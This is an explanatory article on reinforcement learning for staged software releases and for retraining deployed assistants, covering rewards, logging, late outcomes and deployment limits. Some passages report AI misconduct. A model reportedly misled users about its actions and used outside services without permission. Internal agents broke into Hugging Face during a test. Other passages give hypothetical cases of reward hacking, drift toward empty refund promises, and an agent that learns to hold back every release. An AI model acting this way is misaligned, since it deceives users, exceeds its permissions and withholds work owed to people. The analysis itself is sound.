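# Reward design and evaluation for agents that learn from repeated deployments

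## Release decisions as a problem of repeated learning

Software companies usually release a new version in stages. In a staged release, also known as a phased release or staged rollout, a company gives the new version to a small share of its users, watches the results, and then decides whether to widen the share, hold it, narrow it or withdraw the version. Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed schedule that spreads an update over seven days, while Google's Play Console gives them more control over the pace. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describes an algorithm that sets each stage's percentage from the results of the stages before it. When an algorithm makes such decisions for version after version, the company has a learning problem, because the outcomes of each release can inform decisions about the next.

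Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a numerical score, provides the usual tools for problems of this kind. A company can use such a program to decide how widely to release something, or the program may itself be the product, which the company retrains on what happened after the last release.

### A weekly decision

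Suppose a firm runs an AI customer-service assistant for 100,000 users. Every week its engineers finish an updated version, and someone must decide what share of users gets it: 0, 1, 10, 50 or 100%. The rest keep the version that already works.

A round is one cycle of deciding, deploying, observing and updating, and here it lasts a week. The state is the relevant information that the decision-maker has at the start of the round: the current exposure, the number of open faults and last week's complaints. The action is one of the five percentages. The reward is a number that the firm computes from the outcomes, for instance the number of customer problems that the new version solved and the old one would not have, minus a penalty for any harm. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Move up one step if fewer than 2% of exposed users complained, otherwise withdraw" is a policy,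 even though a person wrote it and no algorithm learned it.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice is not obvious. One update in five has a serious fault. At full exposure, a sound update solves 2,000 extra problems a week, and the gain lasts because later versions build on it. Engineers withdraw a faulty update after a week, by which time it has done harm the firm equates to losing 10,000 solved problems. At lower exposure, the benefit and harm shrink in proportion. The expected reward this week is therefore 0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 10,000 = −400 for releasing to everyone, −40 for releasing to 10%, and 0 for holding the update back. A decision-maker who considers only this week's reward holds the update back, learns nothing about it, faces the same calculation next week, and holds it back again.

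The discounted return accounts for later weeks by adding up the rewards as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A factor near 1 gives distant rewards almost full weight, while a small one gives them little. With γ = 0.9 per week, a sound update that reaches everybody from next week onwards is worth 2,000 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18,000 today. If a week at 10% is enough to reveal any serious fault, the cautious release is worth −40 + 0.8 × 18,000 = 14,360, against 14,000 for releasing to everyone at once. Accepting the loss of 40 is an example of exploration, which means taking an action partly for the information it provides. Releasing to 1% would make the loss smaller still, but a thousand users may never run into a rare fault.

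### When today's choice changes tomorrow

Some of the firm's decisions are simpler, such as choosing which of two opening questions the assistant should ask to solve more problems. This is a bandit problem, named after a gambler in front of several slot machines with unknown payoffs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes an algorithm that picks one of K options (the "arms") in each of T rounds and sees only that option's reward. The standard measure of its losses is regret, which is the expected reward of always playing the best arm minus the expected reward of the arms it played. If the first question works 60% of the time and the second 50%, an algorithm that asks the second in 200 of 1,000 conversations has a regret of 600 − 580 = 20 solved problems. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm also sees something about each user before it chooses, such as the product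 they own, so it looks for a good policy instead of one good arm.

A bandit algorithm explores, but its choices affect only what it learns. The next customer has the same kinds of problem whichever question the last one got. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, writes this condition as P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ), which means that, given the present context, the next context does not depend on the action. Exposure decisions break this condition. If a faulty version reaches half the users, next week's decision must be made with a backlog of complaints, engineers busy with repairs, and customers who have given up on the assistant.

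The model for such cases is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The state must include everything from the past that helps to predict what comes next. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes an example from a ride-hailing system that Lyft deployed in 2021, in which sending a driver to one rider moves the driver across town and so changes which matches are possible afterwards.

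Data can partly settle which model fits. Rawat recounts that Horizon, Facebook's platform for reinforcement learning in live products, runs two checks on the data before any training. If nothing in the present state helps to predict the next one, the problem has no sequence to exploit. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts reward, the problem reduces to a bandit. Teams also choose a bandit deliberately, to simplify the problem. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes training the part of Microsoft's support assistant that decides whether to offer a solution or ask a clarifying question. A long conversation could follow that decision, but the team credited the final result to it alone, because learning to steer whole conversations would have needed far more data and engineering.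 That simplification seems sensible for a clarifying question, but it is less suitable for exposure, where the damage from a bad week continues after the week ends.

### The release agent and the retrained model

A release agent is a learning system that chooses whether to hold, widen, narrow or withdraw a release. Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella (2022), in *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning*, built a small one with three states: development (50 testers), partial release (1,000 users) and full release (10,000 users). The agent chooses whether to stay in a state or move to the next, and a failure at any stage sends the software back to development. With more users, faults are found sooner but each causes more downtime, so the reward is a weighted combination of delivery time and downtime. The agent learned as it worked through a record of 136 defects from about 25 hours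 of software testing. Its schedules had on average 2.79 times the downtime for the same delivery time, and 2.72 times the delivery time for the same downtime, compared with the best fixed schedules the researchers found using the whole record. The agent was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it could not see ahead in the record. The result shows that the formulation can run, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would perform with live users, because the record came from testing and not from a real staged release.

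Retrained models have a stronger record in production. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor, the company that makes it, retrains it on whether programmers accept the suggestions. Behdin and colleagues report that one cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Cursor has since applied the method to its larger coding model, Composer, and reports shipping an improved version as often as every five hours.

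The customer-service firm could run both systems, but they would learn at very different speeds. If 20,000 users contact the assistant each week, a retrained assistant would have about a million conversations to learn from in a year, while the release agent would make 52 decisions. The two would also affect each other, since the new assistant can learn only from the users the release agent has let it serve.

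### From decision to update

Both systems go through the same five steps, on different clocks.

| Step | Release agent | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | On Monday the agent reads the state and picks a share, say 10% | In each conversation the assistant picks a reply, now and then one it rates lower |
| Deploy | 10,000 users get the new version | The customer sees the reply |
| Log | The system stores the state, the share, and the probability with which the agent picked it | The system stores the conversation so far, the reply, its probability and the model version |
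| Join | At the end of the week the system attaches solved problems, complaints and outages to Monday's record | As survey answers and requests for a human arrive, the system attaches them to the reply |
| Update | The algorithm adjusts the policy before the next Monday | The firm retrains the assistant and releases the result |

Many of these systems go wrong in logging decisions and joining them to their rewards. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a general service built around this loop at Microsoft. At the moment of decision, the service records the context, the action and the probability that the policy gave to that action, all under a unique key. It adds the reward later under the same key. If the log merely points to a customer database instead of storing the context, the entries may have changed by the time training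 starts, and the algorithm then learns from information that wasn't available when the decision was made. Overrides can also corrupt the log. Suppose that the release agent picks 50% and a manager cuts it to 10%. If the log pairs the manager's 10% with the agent's probability for 50%, the record is false, and later analysis can't correct it.

It is also useful to store outcomes, not just the reward. Horizon keeps business measurements for each decision and computes the reward only at training time, as a weighted sum of those measurements. If the firm changes how heavily it weights complaints, it can recompute the reward for all its old data.

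The record includes the probability because the data usually come from a different policy than the one under study. Data are on-policy when the policy being improved also made the logged decisions, and off-policy when another policy made them. Last year's release decisions, made by human managers, are off-policy data for a new release agent. An analyst can use the logged probabilities to reweight such data and estimate what another policy would have earned, but only for actions that the old policy sometimes took. If the managers never went straight from 1% to 100%, their log has no data on what happens after that jump. Live systems therefore keep some randomness. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes a system in which the learned policy controls most of each advertising campaign's budget and uniformly random choices control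 the rest. Microsoft's support assistant learned from off-policy data and replaced its decision-making policy about once a day. Cursor Tab's training method requires on-policy data, so its update cycle is short because every update makes the earlier data stale.

### Late outcomes, proxy rewards and moving conditions

A customer who is happy with a support assistant's answer may click "yes, this solved my problem" within a minute, while one whose refund never arrives complains ten days later. A model trained before the complaint arrives learns from mostly positive feedback, so it favours answers that earn quick approval. Agarwal and colleagues saw the same problem with fast clicks on "clickbait" headlines. They wait the same length of time after every decision before using it for training, and record a default reward, such as zero, if no feedback has arrived. Ten minutes was enough for headlines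 on Microsoft's MSN news site. A support assistant might need weeks, which conflicts with fast retraining. If there is a new version every five hours, a complaint that takes a week to arrive concerns a model more than thirty versions old. Some outcomes are never observed. Many customers ignore the survey, and a firm that released a version to 10% of its users will not find out what would have happened at 50%.

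Even a reward that is complete and arrives on time is only a proxy for what the people responsible want, perhaps customers who get real help and stay for years. Slivkins calls the reward metric "a convenient proxy" for such long-term aims. Of three available signals, Microsoft's team chose the customer's answer on whether the problem was solved as the main reward, decided against optimising clicks alone, and only monitored requests for a human agent. They also set a fixed rule, which no learned policy could break, that a customer who asks for a human gets one. Without such a rule, an assistant rewarded for fewer handovers could raise its score by making human agents hard to reach, a simple case of reward hacking. On MSN, the proxy worked well. Clicks rose by more than 25% in one section of the page over two weeks, while longer-term measures of engagement held steady or improved. But *When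 Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a test of push notifications at a large consumer marketplace in which optimising a same-day reward would have steered the system against the company's long-term goal. Repeated learning compounds this kind of error because each round trains the next version further towards the same wrong target.

Meanwhile, products, customers and the firm's own priorities change, partly because of the system's past decisions. This non-stationarity makes old outcomes a poorer guide to new ones. On MSN, where breaking news could shift many readers' interests at once, Agarwal and colleagues reset the algorithm's learning rate every day so that it would keep responding to new data. Slivkins recommends giving older data less weight, but adds that the algorithm needs enough data from within each period of stable conditions. A retrained assistant with 20,000 conversations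 a week may have enough, but a release agent that discounts everything older than three months has only about thirteen decisions left to learn from.

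## Setting up the learning problem

### Whether to learn at all

A company that wants to automate its release decisions can choose from three designs. People can write a fixed rule, such as "move up one step after a week without a serious fault", and revise it occasionally. A bandit algorithm learns which option yields the highest reward. A full reinforcement learning algorithm also learns how each option changes the situations that follow. The more an algorithm has to learn, the more rounds it needs and the more mistakes it makes while learning, so the company should have a good reason to use more than a fixed rule.

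| | Fixed rule | Bandit | Full reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Works from the first round | Hundreds or more | Thousands or more, unless there are very few states and actions |
| Delay before outcomes | Any | Short compared with the time between updates | Longer delays are workable if the states in between carry early signs of the outcome |
| Reversibility | Best of the three when a mistake is permanent | Mistakes must be cheap | Mistakes must be cheap, with a fallback for dangerous states |
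| Effect on later states | People must foresee it | The algorithm ignores it | The algorithm learns it |

The main obstacle for the customer-service firm is the small number of rounds, since it updates only once a week. When one update in five had a serious fault, a first week at 10% exposure was worth slightly more than releasing to everyone at once (14,360 against 14,000). With the other figures unchanged, the two options break even at a fault rate of one in six. If the firm had to learn its fault rate from its own updates, its estimate after a year (52 updates) would still have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Telling one in five from one in six with 95% confidence would take about 550 updates, or more than ten years. The two options differ in value by less than 3%, so always starting at 10% loses little even if it is the wrong choice. The wrong choice matters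 more with rare disasters, which are hard to estimate and cause large losses.

Full reinforcement learning does even worse with so few rounds. Rawat simulated a retailer and its supplier placing orders over 500 periods, equivalent to nearly ten years of weekly decisions. A deep Q-network, a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates the long-run value of each action, ended with costs of 211 per period. The best possible policy cost 6.61, a simple stocking rule at each site cost 9.84, and simply ordering the average of past demand every time cost 106. Another algorithm, which started with the right form of policy and learned a model of the supply chain, got down to 8.00. It beat the stocking rule by the end, but its early mistakes meant that it lost about twice as much as that rule over all 500 periods.

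Reinforcement learning has worked in deployment mostly where companies make the same decision millions of times. YouTube used it to nominate some of the videos that a separate system then ranks, and watch time rose by 0.85%. Meta used it to tune a couple of dozen parameters in an existing formula for advertising bids, which improved its main performance measure by about 0.17%. The ride-hailing company DiDi used it to estimate the value of having a driver in each place and fed that estimate into its existing matching algorithm. Drivers' income rose by 1.3% in a five-city test. Each company used the learning algorithm for a small part of a system that already worked and kept the rest. Rawat finds that gains measured against live controls usually range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent, whereas gains measured in simulations or on past data are tens of percent or more. A firm should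 therefore be sceptical of a large gain that nobody has measured live.

A small operator can sometimes make up for a lack of data by simplifying the decision. In 2015 a Chinese budget hotel chain tried a learning system in five Shanghai hotels. The algorithm chose only the average discount on a night's remaining rooms, from three possible values, and a conventional optimiser divided the rooms between booking channels. With ten booking periods and eleven levels of revenue per room, the algorithm had to learn a table of 330 values, which the managers could read. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with a weighted combination of similar hotels. Five hotels are a small sample, and a hotel has a new night to sell every day. The approach still suits a release agent, because "widen or hold" is much easier to learn than a choice among five percentages in every possible state.

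Release decisions fit much of Rawat's profile of a good application. The action is narrow, the firm has a rule to fall back on, and it can reverse most mistakes by withdrawing the version. But a single firm makes too few release decisions. A platform that handles weekly releases for 500 teams would log 26,000 decisions a year, which might be enough if the teams' releases are similar. For a single firm, it makes more sense to model the problem as a Markov decision process and use the model to work out a good fixed rule.

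### Few rounds and costly failures

Releasing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable a company can build, fits this learning problem poorly in almost every respect. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than the current GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes continued a task or used outside services without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and having it persist when a task gets hard. The new model was less likely to give up but did not meet the company's safety standard. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model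 in future versions but gave no new release date, as Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports.

People made this judgment, and a release agent would have had little data to learn it from. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Even at that pace, the company would make only a few dozen release decisions a year, each about a different model. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, so a log of past decisions would contain almost no examples of such a decision. A cancelled release also produces no data from users, which makes it hard to find out afterwards whether the caution was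 justified.

Failures can also occur before release. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. The customer-service firm could set the reward for holding back an update to zero because an unreleased assistant harms nobody. A company testing a frontier model can't assume its unreleased model is harmless, so its decision process would need separate states for different kinds of internal use, each with its own risks.

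A fixed rule could still cover part of the decision, for example by blocking any model that does worse than its predecessor on honesty tests. People would have to choose the tests and the threshold, and decide what to do when a model improves on one measure but gets worse on another.

### A staged rollout as a decision process

Ordinary software is a better candidate, and the small agent that Pritchard and colleagues built is a useful example of how to set up the problem. It has three states: Dev (50 testers), the staged release (1,000 users) and Ops, the full release (10,000 users). Two formulas convert what happens in these states into costs.

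Delivery time is the total time it takes to find and remove the defects, plus the time the software waits in Dev and the staged release before it moves on. Pritchard and colleagues assume that the rate of finding defects is proportional to the number of users, so testing runs nᵢ/n_Dev times faster in state i than in Dev, which is 20 times faster in the staged release and 200 times faster in Ops. A defect that testers would take ten hours to find in Dev appears after 30 minutes in the staged release, or after 3 minutes in Ops.

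The other cost is downtime:

Downtime = MTTR × Σᵢ p₍ₛ₍ᵢ₎₎

Here MTTR is the mean time to resolve a failure, which the researchers set to 10, and p₍ₛ₍ᵢ₎₎ is the share of users exposed when failure i occurs. A failure in Dev adds no downtime because only testers see it. A failure in the staged release adds 10 × 0.1 = 1, and a failure in Ops adds 10. If all 136 defects in the test record appeared in Ops, total downtime would be 1,360.

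The reward combines the two costs with weights that add up to one. Suppose both costs are in hours and each has a weight of 0.5. The table gives the cost of finding the next defect in each state, excluding the waiting time between states.

| Time the testers would need to find the next defect | Dev | Staged release | Ops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5.00 |
| 10 hours | 5.00 | 0.75 | 5.03 |

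Early in testing, when defects turn up every hour, staying in Dev is slightly better. Later, when they are ten hours apart, the staged release is far better. The best action changes while the software is still in the state called "Dev", so the three labels leave out information that helps predict what comes next. A state in a Markov decision process is supposed to include that information. Pritchard and colleagues accept this, treat the problem as non-stationary and let the agent keep adjusting. The alternative is to add information to the state, such as the time since the last defect, but then the agent has more states to learn about from the same 136 defects.

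The agent learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The learning rate α, here 0.15, controls how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ is 0.999999, so the agent gives future rewards almost full weight. For example, suppose the agent values moving from Dev to the staged release at −4. It makes the move, receives a reward of −1, and values its best option in the staged release at −2. The reward plus the discounted value of that option is about −3, so the agent raises its estimate by 0.15 × 1, to −3.85.

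To make the agent explore, the upper-confidence-bound method adds a bonus for actions that it has seldom tried. The agent picks the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c √log((t + 1) / n(s, a))

where t is the current step, n(s, a) is how often it has taken that action in that state, and c is 0.15. At step 999, an action with 10 previous tries gets a bonus of 0.32, and one with 900 tries gets 0.05. The agent will therefore choose the rarer action if its estimated value is no more than 0.27 lower. In the more common version of this bonus, n(s, a) divides the logarithm instead of sitting inside it, so the bonus for any action that the agent keeps using fades over time. In the version above, an action that makes up 1% of the steps keeps a bonus of 0.32 however long the agent runs. Permanent exploration is useful when conditions change, but with live users it means a permanent stream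 of moves that the agent itself rates as worse.

Each fixed rule that beat this agent had two waiting times, one for how long the software should run without failure in Dev before moving on and one for the staged release. The researchers tried 101 values for each, or 10,201 combinations, and kept those with the lowest downtime for a given delivery time or the lowest delivery time for a given downtime. The agent fell short by a factor of 2.79 on downtime and 2.72 on delivery time, mostly at the cautious end. It was competitive when a schedule allowed more than 300 units of downtime, but unlike some fixed rules, it never got below about 70, the equivalent of seven defects appearing in Ops.

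The researchers chose the best waiting times with hindsight. A fairer test would choose them using one record and then run both the rule and the agent on another. With a single record, the researchers could show that changing the weights produces a range of schedules and that the agent is weakest at low downtime. They couldn't show how much the results would vary with a different sequence of defects, or whether anything the agent learned in one release would help in the next. That carryover is the main reason to use a learning system for repeated releases. The defects in a replay also come in the same order whatever the agent does, although repairs in a real release can introduce new ones.

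The customer-service firm would probably find these states and formulas more useful than the learning algorithm. It could apply them to past releases to compare simple waiting rules, or use a method like the one in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, which chooses the size of each stage to stay within a risk budget.

### The cost of changing the policy

An agent working through a test record can freely change its policy after every step. With real users, a new policy may have to pass safety tests and get approval before it is deployed, but once deployed it can gather thousands of outcomes a day. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) therefore count how many times an algorithm has to deploy a new policy, as well as how many samples it uses. Their examples are recommendation systems, teaching software and medical treatment.

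The deployment complexity of an algorithm is the number K of deployments it needs before it can return a policy whose expected return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best possible. Each deployment may collect up to N complete runs of the process. N can be large, but the algorithm must fix it in advance, and N may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. Without this polynomial limit, the algorithm could try every policy in one enormous deployment.

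Huang and colleagues then prove lower bounds on K for problems where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d features and each run lasts H steps. If every deployment uses one deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation, the hardest problems need a number of deployments proportional to d × H. If a deployment can mix policies, for instance by assigning users to different ones at random, the minimum falls to roughly H / log_d(NH).

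Collecting more data per deployment does little to reduce the number of deployments needed. With d = 10 features, H = 100 steps and N = 10,000 runs per deployment, the lower limit is about 1,000 deployments for deterministic policies and 17 for mixed ones, leaving out constant factors. Collecting ten thousand times as much data in each deployment lowers the second figure only from 17 to 10. More data helps so little because an algorithm can't learn about the later steps of a process until it has a policy good enough to reach them. If the first stage of a medical treatment doesn't work, patients drop out, and the doctors have few data on the second stage. Similarly, the customer-service firm can't learn how to manage the third week of a 50% release if its current policy withdraws most versions in the first. Bandit problems don't have this difficulty because they have only one step.

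These limits apply to the hardest problems. A firm may need fewer deployments if its process starts from a wide variety of states or can reach all of them within a few steps. The definition concerns only the final policy and doesn't limit the harm that earlier policies do. Huang and colleagues suggest adding a safety constraint, which anyone releasing software to customers would need.

Companies make this trade-off in different ways. Meta collected data for its bidding system once, by adding random noise to the bids on part of its traffic for two weeks, which lowered performance on that traffic by about half a percent. It trained on 1.2 billion logged steps and deployed only the tuned parameters. Facebook's notification system retrains every day. Rawat reports that it started level with the system it replaced and improved as more of its training data came from its own decisions. Frequent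 deployment suits notifications because a bad notification does little harm. If the customer-service firm needs two weeks to test and approve each new assistant, it has 26 deployments a year. It should use each deployment to try several ways of handling the same problem on randomly chosen customers, because it can't collect any missing data until the next one.

### Retraining as reinforcement learning

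A firm can also run a reinforcement learning loop without intending to. Suppose it keeps the conversations customers marked as solved, discards the rest, and trains the next assistant to imitate the ones it kept. Nobody has written a reward function, and the engineers would probably call the procedure data cleaning. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Gelberg and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of training is a special case of REINFORCE, an early reinforcement learning algorithm, and test how far it can improve a model.

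The researchers used Qwen3 4B, a small language model with four billion parameters, and gave it 1,000 planning puzzles of varying difficulty in each of three domains. In Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks; in Rovers, it plans the work of robots on Mars; and in Sokoban, it pushes boxes through a maze where a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A program called VAL checked every plan. The researchers added each valid plan, along with the model's reasoning, to those collected from earlier generations. If several plans solved the same puzzle, they chose the shortest. Then they fine-tuned the model on this collection to produce the next generation, and repeated the process.

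| Puzzles solved out of 1,000 (average of three runs) | Original model | Generation 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 96.6 | 196% |

Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had 20 steps or fewer, while generation 5 found many with up to 35. Even so, generation 5 failed on roughly 80% or more of the puzzles in every domain.

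The researchers tested the model on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so some of the gain could come from memorization. Memorization alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the training set for the fifth Blocksworld generation had solutions to 356 different puzzles, and the model solved only 154 in an average run. A model reciting stored answers should have solved many more. The model also seems to have been unreliable, since only 38 puzzles were solved in every one of the three runs. A separate set of puzzles would have measured more clearly how well the skill carries over.

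The proof takes only a few lines. Let x be a prompt, y the model's complete response, π(y | x) the probability that the model gives that response, and R(x, y) the reward. REINFORCE changes the model's parameters in the direction of the average of

R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more likely. Now let R be 1 for responses that someone accepted and 0 for the rest. The rejected responses drop out of the average, and what remains is the push to make the accepted ones more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted responses makes exactly the same push. The only difference is its size, since REINFORCE divides by all N responses and fine-tuning by the N₊ accepted ones, so the REINFORCE step is N₊/N times as large. For the original model in Blocksworld, that ratio was about 52 in 1,000.

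When the data include responses from older versions, the match holds only if each of those responses gets an extra weight equal to the old model's probability of producing it divided by the current model's. The match is even looser in practice because the proof concerns a single step from the current model, while Corrêa and colleagues went back to the original model for each generation and made two passes through all the accumulated data. Their preference for short plans also adds something to the reward that the accept-or-reject version leaves out. Even without an exact match, whoever decides which responses go into the training data is deciding what the next model will do more often.

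A made-up example shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose some customers ask for refunds the firm can't give. The assistant explains the appeals process half the time, and customers mark 40% of those conversations as solved. The other half, it promises to look into the refund, and customers mark 60% as solved. If each new assistant copies the mix of responses in the latest conversations marked as solved, the odds of a promise rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 with every generation. Promises make up 60% of responses after one generation, 69% after two and 88% after five, although nobody at the firm decided to reward empty promises.

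Corrêa and colleagues argue that something similar already happens across the industry, because developers train new models on web pages that include text people produced with older models and chose to share. They warn that this implicit reward could work against a model's safety training, and that biases in what people accept could accumulate over generations of models. Their experiment doesn't test either danger, because a program checks the plans and doesn't reward flattery or empty promises.

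VAL also differs from real users in ways that affect the size of the gain. It checks every response and correctly determines whether a plan works, while users skip surveys and make mistakes. Suppose users accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. For a model that solves 52 problems in 1,000, they would accept about 47 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so only a third of the training data would be correct. For a model that solves 800 in 1,000, 97% of the training data would be correct. User feedback is therefore a reasonable substitute for a validator on tasks the model already handles well, but a poor one on tasks where the model usually fails, which are the tasks where VAL helped this model improve.

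One experiment gives a rough idea of what poor feedback would do. When Corrêa and colleagues trained only on valid Blocksworld plans, the fifth generation solved 154 puzzles. When they trained on responses without checking them, it solved 79, despite using over eleven times as much training data. If users' mistakes were random, their feedback would probably lead to a result between the two. But customers' mistakes are often not random, as the refund example suggests, and consistent errors could produce a worse model than training with no selection at all.

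The set of puzzles also stayed the same from one generation to the next, and the proof assumes that prompts come from a fixed source. This makes the problem a contextual bandit. But real customers who get bad advice come back with a worse problem or stop asking, and those who get good advice may bring harder questions. A firm that retrains on accepted conversations can treat the problem as a bandit for simplicity, as Microsoft did with its support assistant, but it should check now and then whether its customers' questions have changed.

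## Writing the reward

### From a list of wants to a number

A firm that retrains its assistant on the conversations customers marked as solved is using a reward, even if nobody wrote one down. Writing one deliberately takes five steps: listing what the firm wants, finding a measure for each item, determining when and for whom each measure will be available, combining the measures into one number, and testing the result in simulation before it affects any customer.

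For the customer-service firm's release agent, the first three steps might produce this table.

| What the firm wants | Measure | When the firm sees it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More problems solved | Customers who click "yes, solved" | Within minutes | Customers who skip the survey |
| No serious harm, such as false promises of refunds | Cost of confirmed complaints | Days to weeks later | Customers who never complain |
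| Customers who stay | Renewed contracts | Months later | Customers whose contracts aren't up yet |
| Prompt improvements | Weeks that a finished version waits | At once | What the waiting version would have achieved |

The best measure in principle may arrive too late for an algorithm that has to update on Sunday night. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) advise teams to choose a reward that will reliably be available when the algorithm updates, even if they would have preferred another. This advice is sensible, but it favours measures that are available quickly, and in this table the favourable results arrive before the unfavourable ones.

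### Losses that arrive late

Suppose a version has a 0.9 probability of being good and a 0.1 probability of being faulty. The firm gains 10 from fully releasing a good version and loses 120 from fully releasing a faulty one. The expected value of a full release is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3. Holding the version back is worth 0, so the agent should hold it back.

Now suppose the firm computes the reward at the end of the week, when only a third of the loss has reached its records. A faulty release seems to cost 40, and the average reward for releasing is 9 − 4 = +5, so the agent learns to release. After 52 such releases, its rewards would add up to about 260, while the firm would have lost about 156.

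| Share of the loss recorded in time | Measured value of releasing | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| One third | +5 | Release |
| 75% | 0 | No preference |
| 90% | −1.8 | Hold |
| 100% | −3 | Hold |

More experience doesn't help, because it only makes the agent's estimate of +5 more precise. The error comes from recording gains and losses at different speeds. If the firm had recorded only a third of the gains, as it did with the losses, the measured value would have been 3 − 4 = −1, and the agent would have held.

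The simplest remedy is to wait, as Microsoft's decision service does before it uses a headline for training. If 90% of the loss arrives within four weeks, the firm can compute the reward then, though the agent will make several decisions before it has the results of the previous few. Recording 90% of the loss is enough in this example, but it would not be with a fault rate of 8%, because releasing would be worth −0.4 and measured as +0.56. Such mistakes do little harm, because they only affect versions that are nearly worth releasing.

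A firm that can't wait for all the losses to arrive can scale up those recorded so far. If a third of losses usually arrive in the first week, it multiplies the first week's losses by three, which turns the 40 back into 120. This correction is right on average as long as new faults are discovered as quickly as old ones were. It fails for a fault that corrupts customers' records unnoticed for a month, because the first week's loss is zero and so is the scaled estimate.

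A third approach is to predict the late outcome from several early ones. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that replace a distant outcome with a function of earlier ones, and others that combine the two. The firm could use its past releases to estimate how crashes, repeat contacts and requests for a human in the first week relate to the final loss. But a prediction that worked for past versions can be wrong when a new version affects the final loss in some other way. An assistant that falsely promises refunds might reduce repeat contacts in the first week, because customers are waiting for their money, so the predicted loss would fall while the actual loss rose.

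Whichever method it uses, the firm should treat an early reward as provisional, recompute it from the stored outcomes when the remaining complaints arrive, and retrain the agent on the corrected reward.

### Customers who never answer

Some outcomes never arrive, and the missing ones are rarely a random sample. Suppose the old assistant solves 600 of every 1,000 problems and the new one solves 550. With either assistant, a fifth of satisfied customers answer the survey. A fifth of dissatisfied customers also answer with the old assistant, but only a tenth do with the new one, because it is so tedious that more of them leave before the survey appears. The old assistant therefore gets 120 favourable answers out of 200, or 60%, while the new one gets 110 out of 155, or 71%, even though it solves fewer problems.

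Counting every missing answer as zero ranks the two assistants correctly here, with 120 out of 1,000 for the old one and 110 for the new one. This works because satisfied customers answer equally often with both assistants. If the new version displayed the survey more prominently, its score could also rise without any improvement in the service. A more dependable check is to contact a small random sample of the customers who didn't answer and ask whether their problem was solved.

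### When holding always wins

A team worried about late losses may overcorrect and reward the agent only for avoiding incidents. Suppose the reward is −120 for a faulty release and 0 in every other case. Releasing the version in the example then has an average reward of −12, and the agent correctly holds it. But the agent would also hold a version with a fault rate of only 1%, because holding guarantees a reward of 0, the highest it can get. Releasing that version has an average reward of −1.2, although its true value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 120 = 8.7.

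Exploration can correct an agent that has too little data, but not one whose reward sometimes penalizes releases and never rewards them. Each trial release can only confirm that pattern. Once the agent holds back every release, its incident record looks perfect, and the firm has no evidence that the caution was unnecessary.

The reward therefore has to include both the benefits of releasing and any harm from holding. Holding is worth zero only if the old version does no harm. Suppose the update repairs a known fault in the old version that costs the firm 5, and the gain of 10 doesn't include that repair. Holding is then worth −5, so releasing at −3 is better. The firm should count the repair only once, either as a benefit of releasing or as a cost of holding.

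The loss from delay is harder to measure because nobody sees a version's benefits while it is waiting. Once the version is released, the firm can estimate the loss by multiplying its weekly benefit by the number of weeks it waited. For versions it would otherwise never release, the firm can measure the benefit only by sometimes releasing one to a small random group.

### A price or a cap

Once each item has a measure, the firm must decide how to trade one against another. Suppose it is choosing among three release policies.

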